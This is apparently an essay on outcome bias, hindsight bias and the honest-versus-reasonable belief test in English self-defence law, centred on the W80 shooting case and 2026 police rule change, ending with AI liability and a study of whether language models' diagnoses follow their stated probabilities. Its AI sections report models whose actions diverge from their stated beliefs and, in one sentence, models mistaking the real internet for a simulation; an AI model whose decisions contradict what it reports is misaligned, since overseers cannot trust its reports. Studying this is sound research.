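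The fifth experiment tested a case in which a bad outcome should have improved people's opinion of the decider. Its 111 participants imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that each of them would win $20 if the student drew a red card. One was an ordinary deck, half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. In two of the four conditions, the student drew from the mystery deck first, replaced the card, and then switched to the ordinary deck.

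If every mixture of colours was equally likely at the start, one red card raises the chance of red from the mystery deck to about 2/3, and one black card lowers it to about 1/3. Switching to an even chance was therefore a mistake after a win and a good move after a loss. But among participants who saw the student win both times, 13 became more willing to let the student decide for them again and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw the student lose both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

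The remaining possibility is that participants didn't believe what the experimenters told them. Baron and Hershey concede this but reply that the judgement is still biased if people have no good reason for their disbelief. I find this convincing for the roulette wheel and the cards, but slightly less so for the surgery, because real physicians usually know more about a patient than a short description contains.

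### Leaving a child by the bath

Baron and Hershey's deciders had accurate beliefs about the risks. *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck* (Young, Nichols and Saxe, 2010) uses scenarios in which people act on beliefs that may be false or unjustified. In one, Mitch is preparing a bath for his two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. He tells the boy to stay put, believes he will, and leaves him alone by the tub.

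Philosophers usually compare a lucky father, whose son stays out of the tub as he expected, with an unlucky one, whose son climbs in and drowns. The two fathers differ both in whether their belief was true and in whether the child was harmed. Young and colleagues separated these two differences by adding an "extra lucky" father, whose son climbs in but comes to no harm. They also varied the father's reason for his belief. In some versions the son always does what he is told, in others he never does, and in the rest his obedience isn't mentioned. This gave nine versions of each of 54 scenarios, and each participant read one version of each scenario.

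Mitch has the same belief in every version, so someone who judged him only by his beliefs would rate him the same each time. The other standards make different predictions:

| Basis of judgement | Reason for the belief matters | Falsehood matters when nobody is harmed | Harm matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural standard | no | no | no |
| Substantive standard | yes | no | no |
| Fact-relative standard | no | no | yes |
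| Blame in the experiments | yes | yes | yes |

Nineteen adults rated blame while in a brain scanner, and 42 students rated both blame and whether the person they were judging had good reason for the belief. Both groups blamed people with bad reasons for their beliefs more than people with good reasons. This follows the substantive standard, and it is hard to explain if people judge only by the decider's beliefs.

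But participants also blamed Mitch more when his son got into the tub than when the boy stayed put, even if Mitch had the same reason for his belief and the boy was unharmed. In the scanner group, this effect was clearly larger than the effect of harm. Among the students, the difference was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The extra blame seems to arise because people consider a belief less justified when it turns out to be false. Another 24 students, who rated only justification, gave false beliefs lower ratings even when the stated reasons were good. Statistical analysis of the 42 students' answers suggested that lower justification ratings accounted for part of the extra blame. Harm, by contrast, seemed to increase blame directly, and participants then rated the belief as less justified, perhaps to make sense of the blame they had already assigned.

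Young and colleagues say that their results don't show whether it is rational to treat false beliefs as less justified. The defence of outcome-based judgement is stronger here than in the surgery case, because the scenario doesn't state how likely the boy was to disobey. A child who "always" does what he is told may obey nearly every time or just most of the time, and the boy's climbing into the tub is some evidence that he obeyed just most of the time. If he did, his father probably had evidence of it too. Giving a precise probability, as Baron and Hershey did, would have removed this ambiguity.

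### The flood on the strawberry farm

People who know that something happened tend to exaggerate how likely it was beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It differs from outcome bias, which can occur even when the probability is fixed. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by asking people who knew an outcome what probability others would give without that knowledge. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

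Hindsight matters in law because a finding of negligence often depends on how foreseeable the harm was. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main scenario, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one version, while in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and two children die.

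Participants rated whether Ms Russel was aware of a substantial risk, which would make her reckless, and whether she should have been aware of one, which would make her negligent. The first question is about what she believed, and the second is close to asking what her evidence supported. Neither answer should depend on whether the river later rose, unless the flood is evidence about the risk.

In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. Those who read about the flood thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry season. They also considered her more negligent and more deserving of blame. The outcome seemed to affect blame only by changing how people judged her reasons and negligence. For punishment, about two thirds of the effect was direct. Nobes (2023) similarly found that outcomes affected blame mainly through perceived negligence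 and affected punishment directly.

To find out whether people endorse these effects, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 other participants both versions side by side. The effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. More than 60% of participants rated the two farmers the same on each question except punishment, where 49% did. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't think outcomes should affect judgments of probability or negligence, so the larger effects among people who saw only one version are errors by the participants' own standards. They don't draw this conclusion about punishment, because many people seem to think it should depend on the harm done.

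This is a useful test of what people endorse, but it doesn't fully answer the defence. Someone who doesn't know how often a river floods should learn something from a flood, and could reasonably give the two farms different probabilities even when comparing them. A side-by-side comparison may also encourage people to be consistent for its own sake. Still, the storm is described as one that nobody saw coming, so it is hard to justify judging Ms Russel much more negligent.

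Hindsight bias seems difficult to prevent. In the third experiment, 175 people estimated the chance of a flood before learning what happened, but estimating first didn't significantly reduce the effect of the outcome on their later ratings. According to Kneer and Skoczeń, the most effective remedy was having an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand, which courts sometimes do. This should reduce hindsight bias, but Baron and Hershey's participants were told the probability from the start and still rated decisions more harshly when they turned out badly. An expert's figure may therefore not remove all outcome bias.

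Legal training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan reported hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

### What people mean by "rational" and "reasonable"

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) show in *Folk standards of sound judgment* that ordinary speakers distinguish "rational" from "reasonable", but the distinction does not match the one between procedural and substantive standards. Participants described a rational person as logical, analytical and unemotional, and a reasonable person as honest, kind and fair. They expected a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable person to accept one that was good enough. Asking people whether a decision was rational or reasonable may therefore not reveal which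 standard they use.

Several experiments used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to share with an anonymous stranger. Participants expected reasonable people to share more than rational people. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, 303 of 387 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected this of a rational person. When choosing someone to act for them in games, negotiations and legal disputes, people tended to want a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side.

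Participants thought it reasonable, but not kind, to stop cooperating with someone who had just defected. Grossmann and colleagues found that people in Pakistan, like those in North America, expected reasonable people to share more than rational people. The difference was smaller among bankers than among street merchants and rural villagers. *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, a later preprint, treats the two words as referring to two kinds of deliberate judgement, with "rational" covering rule-based reasoning about well-defined problems.

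The player in a Dictator Game knows how much money there is and what will happen to it, so judging the choice by the procedural or the substantive standard must give the same result. The participants disagreed about the loss function $L$, particularly about how much weight to give other people's losses.

A survey that asked whether Mitch's decision was "rational" might therefore measure whether people thought he was calculating or caring, rather than whether they judged him by his beliefs or by his evidence. It is safer to vary the beliefs and the evidence separately and see which changes the ratings. Young and colleagues did half of this by changing Mitch's reasons while keeping his belief fixed. The other half would be to keep his reasons fixed and change how confident he was that his son would stay put.

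## Officer W80: honest belief and reasonable belief in English law

On 11 December 2015, a Metropolitan Police firearms officer known as W80 shot Jermaine Baker dead in a parked car in Wood Green, London. W80 believed Baker was reaching for a gun, but Baker did not have one. The dispute in nearly ten years of legal proceedings was about whether W80's belief had to be reasonable as well as honest. Hardly anyone disputed that it was honest.

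### A hand moving towards a bag

The UK Supreme Court judgment *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (Lloyd-Jones and Stephens, 2023) gives the facts. Two months before the shooting, police had arrested Izzet Eren and another man on a stolen motorbike with a loaded sub-machine gun and a loaded handgun. Eren's cousin and others then planned to free the pair from a prison van on its way to Wood Green Crown Court. The police found out, hid listening devices in the gang's stolen Audi, and told the firearms officers that the men in the car had guns and intended to use them.

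On the morning of the hearing, Baker and two other men were waiting in the Audi. Its windows had steamed up, so the officers couldn't see how many people were inside or what they were doing. W80 opened the front passenger door and pointed his weapon at Baker. According to W80, officers had told Baker to put his hands on the dashboard, but he moved them quickly towards a shoulder bag on his chest. W80 fired once. The bag contained no firearm, though police found an imitation machine gun in the back of the car.

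In 2022, a public inquiry led by Clement Goldstone, a former judge, found that W80 had "an honest and genuine belief" that Baker was reaching for a firearm, and that this belief was wrong. Goldstone applied the test used in criminal cases and concluded that W80 had killed Baker lawfully. According to Police Professional's *Supreme Court dismisses appeal of officer who shot Jermaine Baker*, the inquiry criticised the planning of the operation but considered it reasonable to assume that someone in the car had a real gun.

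The briefing gave W80 good reason to think that there was a gun in the car, but no information about what Baker was doing with his hands. The police watchdog, now called the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), accepted that W80 honestly thought Baker was reaching for a gun, but argued that a disciplinary panel could find this mistake unreasonable. It relied on audio recordings in which some officers told Baker to put his hands up, so he might have been obeying them. The wound to Baker's wrist suggested that his hand was at about neck height with the palm towards the windscreen. W80 had also fired almost immediately after opening the door.

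The shouts count against W80 only if he heard them, because otherwise they were not part of his possessed evidence. The wound did not exist until he fired, so it matters only as a clue to what he could have seen. The complaint about timing concerns obtainable evidence, because another second of looking might have shown him an empty hand. If Baker had been armed, W80 might also have been killed by waiting.

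### Trigger and response

English courts ask two questions about self-defence. The first, the trigger, is what the person genuinely believed was happening. The second, the response, is whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances. Courts treat "reasonable" and "proportionate" as synonyms here.

In the expected-loss formula, the trigger determines which probabilities to use, and the response determines how much the possible losses count. A defendant can't choose their own weights for those losses. Someone who honestly believes that a stranger is about to slap them is not allowed to shoot the stranger, however much they hate being slapped. The procedural standard takes the decider's aims as given, so even the most lenient English test of self-defence applies that standard only to the trigger.

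In criminal cases, section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 governs both the defendant's belief and the reasonableness of the force. The jury decides whether the force was reasonable in "the circumstances as D believed them to be", where D is the defendant. D can rely on a genuinely held belief even if it was an unreasonable mistake, unless the mistake resulted from voluntary drinking or drug-taking.

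Section 76 also allows the jury to treat the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that D never held it. Lord Lane had already said in *R v Williams* (1984) that an unreasonable mistake may be "a powerful reason" for rejecting a defendant's claim of honest belief. How powerful it is depends on how many officers would shoot because they believed they were in danger, compared with how many would shoot without that belief. Suppose that 1% of officers would shoot without believing they were in danger. If another 60% would believe they were in danger and shoot, the probability that an officer who shot and claims that belief is telling the truth is 60/61, or about 98%. If the belief is so unreasonable that only 2% would form it and shoot, the probability falls to 2/3. On these figures, a panel deciding on the balance of probabilities should still accept that the belief was honest.

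### Three tests for a mistaken belief

In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords considered a claim for battery after a police officer had shot a man dead. Lord Scott set out three possible tests for a person who claims self-defence:

1. Judge the need for force on the facts as the person honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was mistaken and unreasonable.
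2. Judge it on the facts as the person honestly believed them to be, but let the person rely on a mistake only if it was a reasonable one.
3. Require the person to show that there was in fact an imminent and real risk of attack.

The House of Lords kept solution 1 for criminal cases and adopted solution 2 for civil claims, so lawyers call them the criminal law test and the civil law test. For the trigger, solution 1 matches the procedural standard and solution 3 matches the fact-relative standard. Solution 2 is closest to the substantive standard, but the two sometimes give different results. In every case in the table, an officer shoots someone, and the shot is proportionate to the threat the officer believes exists.

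| Belief that the person is drawing a gun | Solution 1 (criminal) | Solution 2 (civil) | Solution 3 | Substantive standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable and true | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Reasonable but false | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Unreasonable and false | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Unreasonable but true | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The last row is the lucky version of Clifford's shipowner. Solution 2 restricts only mistakes, so an officer who shoots on a baseless hunch passes if the hunch is right. This makes sense in a claim for damages, because a man who was in fact drawing a gun on the officer has little ground for complaint. It makes less sense in police discipline, since the lucky officer needs retraining as much as the unlucky one. The IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) describes the civil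 law test in two ways. In one passage, officers breach the test when their honest belief is "unreasonably mistaken", but decision-makers are given a question about the circumstances as the officer "honestly and reasonably believed them to be". Read literally, that question would also exclude a lucky hunch.

Solution 2 also differs from the substantive standard because it requires the officer to believe in the danger. Suppose an officer has strong evidence that a man is drawing a gun but doesn't believe it, and shoots him out of anger. The evidence supported shooting, so the officer passes the substantive standard for the same reason as Doctor C, who gave the right treatment out of habit. But the officer fails solutions 1 and 2, which both require an honest belief.

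Lloyd-Jones and Stephens consider it inaccurate to call the criminal law test "subjective" and the civil law test "objective", as many lawyers do, because each test has elements of both. Under the criminal law test, the reasonableness of a belief is evidence of its honesty, and the jury judges the response by an objective standard. The civil law test still starts from what the person believed. Beliefs can also affect the judgement of the response. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that if an officer in the heat of the moment did no more than they genuinely thought necessary, that is strong evidence that the force was reasonable (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

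### Punishment and the rights of the person shot

Lord Scott defended having two tests on the ground that criminal and civil law have different purposes. Criminal courts punish people, and they generally shouldn't punish anyone for the consequences of an honest mistake. Civil courts have to balance one person's rights against another's. If A attacks B because of an unreasonable belief that B is about to attack, A's honesty may be a reason not to punish A, but Lord Scott did not think it followed that A's mistake cancels B's right not to suffer violence.

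The principle that honest mistakes should not be punished has exceptions, as Lord Scott acknowledged. The modern law of self-defence grew out of *R v Morgan* (1976), in which the House of Lords held that an honest belief in consent was a defence to rape even if there were no reasonable grounds for it. Parliament has since required a belief in consent to be reasonable, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, so English law does punish some honest mistakes. The best explanation for treating self-defence more leniently is probably lack of time, because a person who thinks an attack is imminent can't stop to check, while a person who is unsure about consent can ask. This explanation fits W80 well, but it fits less well when someone has spent a week brooding over a neighbour's imagined threats and then mistakes a raised hand for an attack.

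The argument from B's rights, on the other hand, seems to support liability even for reasonable mistakes. If Baker posed no threat, he had the same right not to be shot whether or not W80's mistake was reasonable. Lord Scott saw this and said that solution 3 had a good deal to be said for it, but nobody had argued for it in *Ashley*, so the question remained open. He also suggested that if someone else's careless information had contributed to the mistake, that person might have to share the liability. Solution 3 is harsh as a judgement of the officer's decision, but it is quite reasonable as a rule about who should compensate the family, particularly if the force that supplied the bad intelligence pays a share.

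### The hayrick by the cottages

Civil courts had rejected a person's honest best judgement as a defence long before *Ashley*. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), the defendant had built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire, and people repeatedly warned him of the danger over five weeks. He said he would "chance it". He made a kind of chimney through the rick, but the rick still caught fire, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

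Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, because it was only his misfortune if he lacked the highest intelligence. The Court of Common Pleas refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that this test would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He kept to the rule that people must take the care a man of ordinary prudence would take. Lawyers now call this figure the reasonable person.

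Tindal thought that the lawyers' test would be too vague to serve as a rule. This seems exaggerated, since criminal juries regularly decide what a defendant honestly believed. Lord Scott's later argument about B supports Tindal's conclusion better. If poor judgement excused Menlove, his neighbour, who had done nothing wrong, would have to bear the loss.

Menlove's beliefs may not have been the problem. He said he would chance it, so he presumably saw some risk. He may have estimated the risk correctly and cared little about the cottages. If so, he could have passed both the procedural and substantive standards, because both use the decider's own losses. He would still fail Tindal's rule, because a prudent person gives some weight to a neighbour's property.

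In another respect, the reasonable-person standard is more forgiving than the substantive standard, which requires the best option given the evidence, even if a person of ordinary prudence might not find it. An officer who has one second to interpret a moving hand may make a mistake that most well-trained officers would make. A court could call that mistake reasonable even if hours of analysis could show that what the officer saw and heard in that second was evidence against the belief.

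### Which test for police discipline?

Police disciplinary panels don't fit neatly into Lord Scott's division, because they neither punish crimes nor award damages. The regulations that applied in 2015 required any force an officer used to be "necessary, proportionate and reasonable in all the circumstances", but didn't specify how to treat an officer who was mistaken about the circumstances.

The Crown Prosecution Service decided not to charge W80, but in 2018 the IOPC ordered the Metropolitan Police (the Met) to bring disciplinary proceedings. W80 challenged the order, arguing that the IOPC should have used the criminal law test. The High Court agreed with him, mainly because the police Code of Ethics told officers to justify force by their "honestly held belief". The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in 2020. It held that neither the criminal nor the civil law test applied, and that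 a panel should ask whether the force had been necessary, proportionate and reasonable in all the circumstances.

The Supreme Court rejected this idea in 2023, for a reason that applies well beyond police law. Nobody can judge whether force was reasonable in all the circumstances without first deciding which circumstances to consider. As W80's counsel pointed out, W80 believed there was a deadly threat when there was none, so a panel couldn't assess the shot against both the real circumstances and the believed ones at once. Panels that tried would weigh the two differently and reach inconsistent results.

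The court then chose the civil law test, mainly because of the purpose of police discipline. It also gave some weight to a change in wording: regulations before 2008 had told officers never to "knowingly" use more force than was reasonable, and the 2008 version dropped "knowingly". The 2008 regulations followed a report by William Taylor, a former police commissioner, which recommended moving from blame towards learning and improvement. Officers would learn little from unreasonable mistakes if an honest belief ended the panel's inquiry. The judges suggested that such a mistake might be remedied by retraining or a move to another post. They also thought the public would have more confidence in the police if panels could examine these mistakes.

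Under the civil law test, a panel judges the officer only on the information the officer was aware of at the time, so an officer who relies on faulty intelligence isn't necessarily being unreasonable. This is less demanding than the duty of Trans Union's directors to inform themselves, and it is better suited to split-second decisions than to those made over an afternoon.

W80's hearing opened on 6 October 2025. The IOPC's *Disciplinary panel finds Met officer who shot Jermaine Baker has no case* (2025) reports that the panel dismissed the allegations nine days later, after the Met had presented the evidence, finding that he had no case to answer. The civil law test applied to this hearing. Anyone who passes that test also passes the criminal law test, so the choice between them, which had taken years of litigation, did not affect the result.

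Both sides saw the outcome as proof that the system had failed. Baker's mother, Margaret Smith, said in Rayo's *Misconduct hearing for Met firearms officer thrown out* that the Met had done everything it could to avoid scrutiny. She had no faith in a hearing run by the Met, although the Metropolitan Police's *Misconduct case against firearms officer W80 dismissed* describes the panel as independently chaired. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former Met commissioner, complained in the Lords that the case had gone through the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court without anybody noticing that there was no case to answer. His complaint is fair about the delay but not about the judges, who had to decide which test applied. The Supreme Court expressly gave no opinion on the merits of the shooting.

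### The return to honest belief

Another shooting prompted the government to reconsider the test. In October 2024, a jury acquitted Sergeant Martyn Blake of murdering Chris Kaba, whom he had shot in 2022, but Blake could still face dismissal under the civil law test. The government asked Tim Godwin, a former senior police officer, and Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge, to review the rules. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025) advised the government to return to the criminal law test.

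Godwin and Fulford were mainly concerned about the W80 ruling's effect on armed officers. They wrote that the ruling had acquired "something of a totemic status" and discouraged officers from taking or keeping firearms roles, which are voluntary. The National Police Chiefs' Council told them that the number of armed officers had fallen by 583, or 8.8%, since April 2019. This is weak evidence about the ruling, because the decline began four years before it and before the High Court's decision in the same case. They accepted that the causes of the decline were complex. They had expected statistics to influence their conclusions heavily, but treated the review as mostly a choice between competing policy arguments.

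They also disputed the Supreme Court's claim about learning. The College of Policing revised its guidance on armed policing even though the inquiry had found that W80 acted lawfully, so the police can learn from a shooting without finding anyone guilty of misconduct. This is a good answer for deaths that lead to a public inquiry, but it is less convincing for everyday uses of force, of which police recorded over 812,000 in 2024–25. The IOPC warned the reviewers that under the criminal law test, officers who used force on unreasonable beliefs, possibly repeatedly, could stay in the service undisciplined.

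The charity Inquest and its associated lawyers raised the possibility that an officer might honestly see a Black man as dangerous because of a racial stereotype. Under the criminal law test, a panel would normally disregard the stereotype. The rule that unreasonableness is evidence of dishonesty doesn't help much here, because it works best against beliefs that almost nobody would form. If many people share a prejudice, it is easy to believe that a particular officer sincerely acted on it.

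Supporters of the change emphasised consistency. An officer could face a criminal trial, an inquest and a misconduct hearing over the same moment, with different rules in each. The lawyer John Beggs called this a "mishmash of jeopardies". Lord Scott's point that different proceedings have different purposes answers this in principle, but ten years of proceedings are still hard to live through. Shorter proceedings might have resolved much of this grievance without changing the test.

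In the government's announcement, *Rule change to support police facing dangerous situations*, the Met commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, welcomed the change and said that officers would be judged on what they honestly believed at the time, not on what others conclude with "frame by frame hindsight". In law, the civil test also excludes hindsight, because it considers only what the officer knew. But the experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń and by Young and colleagues give Rowley's worry some support. People rate a belief as less justified once they know it was false, and an actor as more negligent once they know of harm. A panel deciding whether an officer who killed someone made a reasonable mistake is exposed to both effects. Judgements of honesty may be less affected, though nobody in the debate offered evidence on that.

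In the January 2026 debate, Baroness O'Loan, a former police ombudsman in Northern Ireland, proposed writing the civil law test into the regulations. She argued that without it, panels might never identify unreasonable beliefs, "however dangerous and widespread", or the conditions that produced them. Levitt replied that the reviewers had found a need for more confidence and consistency in the disciplinary system. In the same speech, she refused to give armed officers a more lenient criminal defence than other people, saying this would create a two-tier justice system. O'Loan withdrew her amendment, then brought it back in March. Parallel Parliament records that the Liberal Democrat Baroness Doocey then supported her aim and asked for a clear public explanation of the test, rather than an assurance that ministers would sort it out behind the scenes.

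### The rules since June 2026

The government made the change through regulations that Parliament could annul but did not have to approve, and they took effect on 30 June 2026. *Police misconduct and use of force*, a guide by the law firm Weightmans, quotes the new standard: "Police officers only use force when they honestly believe this to be necessary." Under the standard's second sentence, the force should be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. Panels still decide the facts on the balance of probabilities.

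Taken literally, the new wording repeats the problem the Supreme Court found in the Court of Appeal's approach. The first sentence requires an honest belief, but the second leaves unclear whether the force must be reasonable in the circumstances as the officer believed them to be or as they actually were. Weightmans and the IOPC both read it as meaning the believed circumstances, as the government clearly intended, though a few more words would have made this explicit.

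Ministers had promised in October 2025 that the change would "not water down standards" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). For most officers this is true, because the two tests give the same result whenever the belief is reasonable. The tests differ only when an honest belief is both unreasonable and false (the third row of the table above). Officers in that position used to be in breach and now are not. This seems clearly a lower standard for them, even if it is a fairer one.

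The civil law test still formally governs allegations that came to the authorities' attention before 30 June 2026. But in July the IOPC decided that if an officer has a case to answer only under that test, disciplinary action is no longer justified and the proceedings should end, unless there are exceptional circumstances. It reasoned that officers could otherwise be dismissed for conduct that would not be misconduct today. It gave Blake's case as the starkest example, and in August it announced that it was withdrawing the proceedings against him (IOPC, 2026). W80 did not benefit from the reform, because the panel had cleared him eight days before the government published the review.

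### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin discuss how the law should treat decisions made by computer programs. They point out that liability in criminal law, copyright and free speech law often depends on what someone intended, and argue that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way humans do. If courts insisted on finding an intention, people might escape liability by giving risky tasks to programs.

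Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead. Courts could ascribe an intention to a program based on its behaviour, or compare its conduct with what reasonable care would require. Either way, the people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible. Using a program instead of a human should not lower their duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public official who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that invents a criminal record for a senator may have neither state of mind. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could ask whether the company behind the model had taken reasonable precautions against such inventions.

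Lord Scott's reasoning supports applying the reasonable-belief standard to programs. He accepted unreasonable beliefs in criminal cases to spare people punishment for honest mistakes, but nobody is seeking to punish a program. He required reasonable beliefs in civil cases to protect the interests of the person harmed, and those interests remain when a program causes the harm. For example, Menlove's neighbour would have suffered the same loss if a badly designed program had been in charge of the hayrick.

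One objection is that a lack of intentions doesn't imply a lack of beliefs. The dispute about W80 concerned what he believed, and researchers can test whether an AI system's beliefs guide its decisions by checking whether the decisions change when its credence changes. They have also examined the professed beliefs of Claude models that mistook the real internet for a simulation. Ayres and Balkin could reply that their proposal doesn't depend on what the program believed, because the person harmed deserves protection either way. This is a good reply as far as compensation is concerned.

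It is also unclear what courts should compare a program with. Tindal could rely on a shared idea of ordinary human prudence, but a medical program may hold far more information about rare diseases than any doctor and be unable to examine the patient. The standard of a reasonable doctor would therefore demand too little of the program's medical knowledge and perhaps too much of its observations. Courts could compare it with other programs, but then the standard would rise with every new model, and a whole generation of programs with the same defect would meet it.

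An evidence-relative test also requires deciding what evidence the program had. For W80, the Supreme Court counted the information he was aware of. A language model has the text it is given, but it has also been trained on much more text, some of which it can recall only if asked in the right way. If the training data included a warning about a drug and the model failed to mention it, lawyers could argue over whether the model had that evidence, could have obtained it, or neither.

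But the people who work at the companies behind these programs do have intentions and beliefs. A developer who unreasonably thinks a model is safe and one who knows it is dangerous may release the same product with the same safeguards. An objective standard of conduct treats them alike, while most people would want to punish only the second. Ayres and Balkin's proposal therefore works better as a rule for compensation than as a replacement for criminal rules that depend on what people knew.

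Objective standards also give limited help in correcting the program. The Supreme Court wanted panels to examine W80's belief because an unreasonable mistake might call for retraining. A developer whose medical program wrongly withholds treatment likewise has to find out whether the program underestimated the probability of illness, as Doctor A did, or estimated it correctly and failed to act on it, as Doctor B did. A court applying only an objective standard would hold the developer liable in both cases without needing to determine which fault the program had.

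## Language models diagnosing patients: testing whether decisions follow stated beliefs

A developer can ask a medical program how probable an illness is and compare the answer, called an elicited belief, with the program's diagnosis. A language model will give a number in reply to almost any such question, but the number may have little to do with how it diagnoses. Anyone applying the procedural standard to a language model therefore first has to find out whether its elicited beliefs predict its diagnoses.

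Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests of whether a model's decisions follow its stated beliefs. In one conversation, they give the model a short description of a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with a certain abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and ask for the probability that the patient has structural heart disease. In a fresh conversation, they give it the same description and ask whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. Together, the two answers amount to diagnosing the disease, ruling it out or deferring. Yamin and colleagues keep the conversations separate because asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next, and the same might be true of models.

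### Does the diagnosis reveal more than the number?

According to the first test, once we know the probability $p$ that the model stated, its action $a$ should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill:

$$P(\text{ill}\mid p,a)=P(\text{ill}\mid p).$$

Here are invented figures for two models. Each model gives each of the same 200 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and diagnoses illness in 100 of the 200. Of the 200 patients, 60 are ill.

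| Diagnosis | Patients | Really ill, first model | Really ill, second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Well | 100 | 30 | 10 |

The first model passes because, although it gives different diagnoses to patients with the same stated probability, the differences are unrelated to who is ill. The second model fails because the patients it diagnosed as ill are five times as likely to be ill as the others. It must have responded to something about these patients that its stated probability of 0.3 leaves out. Predicting illness from the stated probability alone would give a mean squared error of 0.21. Using the diagnosis as well would lower the error to 0.17, a 19% reduction.

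We can run this test without knowing how bad the model considers a missed illness or a false alarm. Whatever its losses, a decider with a credence of 0.3 faces the same expected losses with each of these patients. Its choices might still vary between patients out of indecision or carelessness, but that variation can't track the illness, because everything it knows about the illness is already in the 0.3. The credence also doesn't need to be accurate. If 90 of the 200 patients were ill, 45 in each row, the first model's 0.3 would be too low, but the model would still pass.

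The argument assumes that the losses depend only on the diagnosis and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model honestly states a 0.3 probability of illness for both old and young patients but assigns a greater loss to missing an illness in the old, so it diagnoses them more readily. If 0.3 is also slightly too low for the old, the diagnoses will carry information about illness beyond the stated probability, and an honest model will fail the test. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because, if the losses could depend on anything in the patient's description, one could explain any pattern of diagnoses without mentioning beliefs.

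### Do choices move with the number?

A model that stated random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass the first test, because neither would carry any information about the patient. The second test therefore checks whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

If the only options were "ill" and "well", the share of patients diagnosed as ill should rise with the model's stated probability of illness. Deferring complicates this, because a sensible model might defer most often when that probability is in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues therefore score each action by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. In these invented data, ruling the illness out scores 0, deferring scores 0.5 and diagnosing it scores 1.

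| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.85 |

The average score rises at each step, so this model passes. To see why it should rise, let $q_a$ be the share of action $a$ at probability $p$, let $q'_a$ be its share at a higher probability $p'$, and let $d_a$ be its score. Yamin and colleagues allow for deciders who choose partly at random or out of habit, by subtracting a penalty from the expected utility of each mix of actions. At $p$, the decider does at least as well with the mix $q$ as with $q'$. At $p'$, it does at least as well with $q'$ as with $q$. Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

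$$(p'-p)\Big(\sum_a q'_a d_a-\sum_a q_a d_a\Big)\ge 0,$$

so the average score can't fall as the probability rises.

The scores depend on the model's unknown utilities, so a computer searches for scores that fit. It sorts the stated probabilities into five groups and looks for scores between 0 and 1 that make the smallest rise in average score from one group to the next as large as possible. If that smallest rise is positive, some set of utilities fits the choices, whereas a negative value means that none does. Suppose a model with only two options diagnosed illness in 10% of patients at low stated probabilities, 70% at middling ones and 30% at high ones. Its best result would be −0.4, so it would clearly fail the test.

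Leaving the utilities open makes the test lenient. A model would pass even if it diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability of illness rose, because the search would choose utilities that favor wrong diagnoses, scoring "well" above "ill" for a patient who is ill.

### Sixteen combinations

Yamin and colleagues used four tasks. The heart disease task drew on a set of more than 100,000 hospital records from Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes task on a large US telephone survey. The other two used probability models of fever and of crying in infants that an expert in paediatric medicine had built. The researchers ran each task on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), with 200 cases and five repetitions for each combination.

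All 16 combinations failed the first test, because the action always carried statistically detectable information about illness beyond the stated probability. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the stated probability and the action together.

| Model | Average improvement in prediction from adding the action | Tasks with a clear pass on the second test |
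| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
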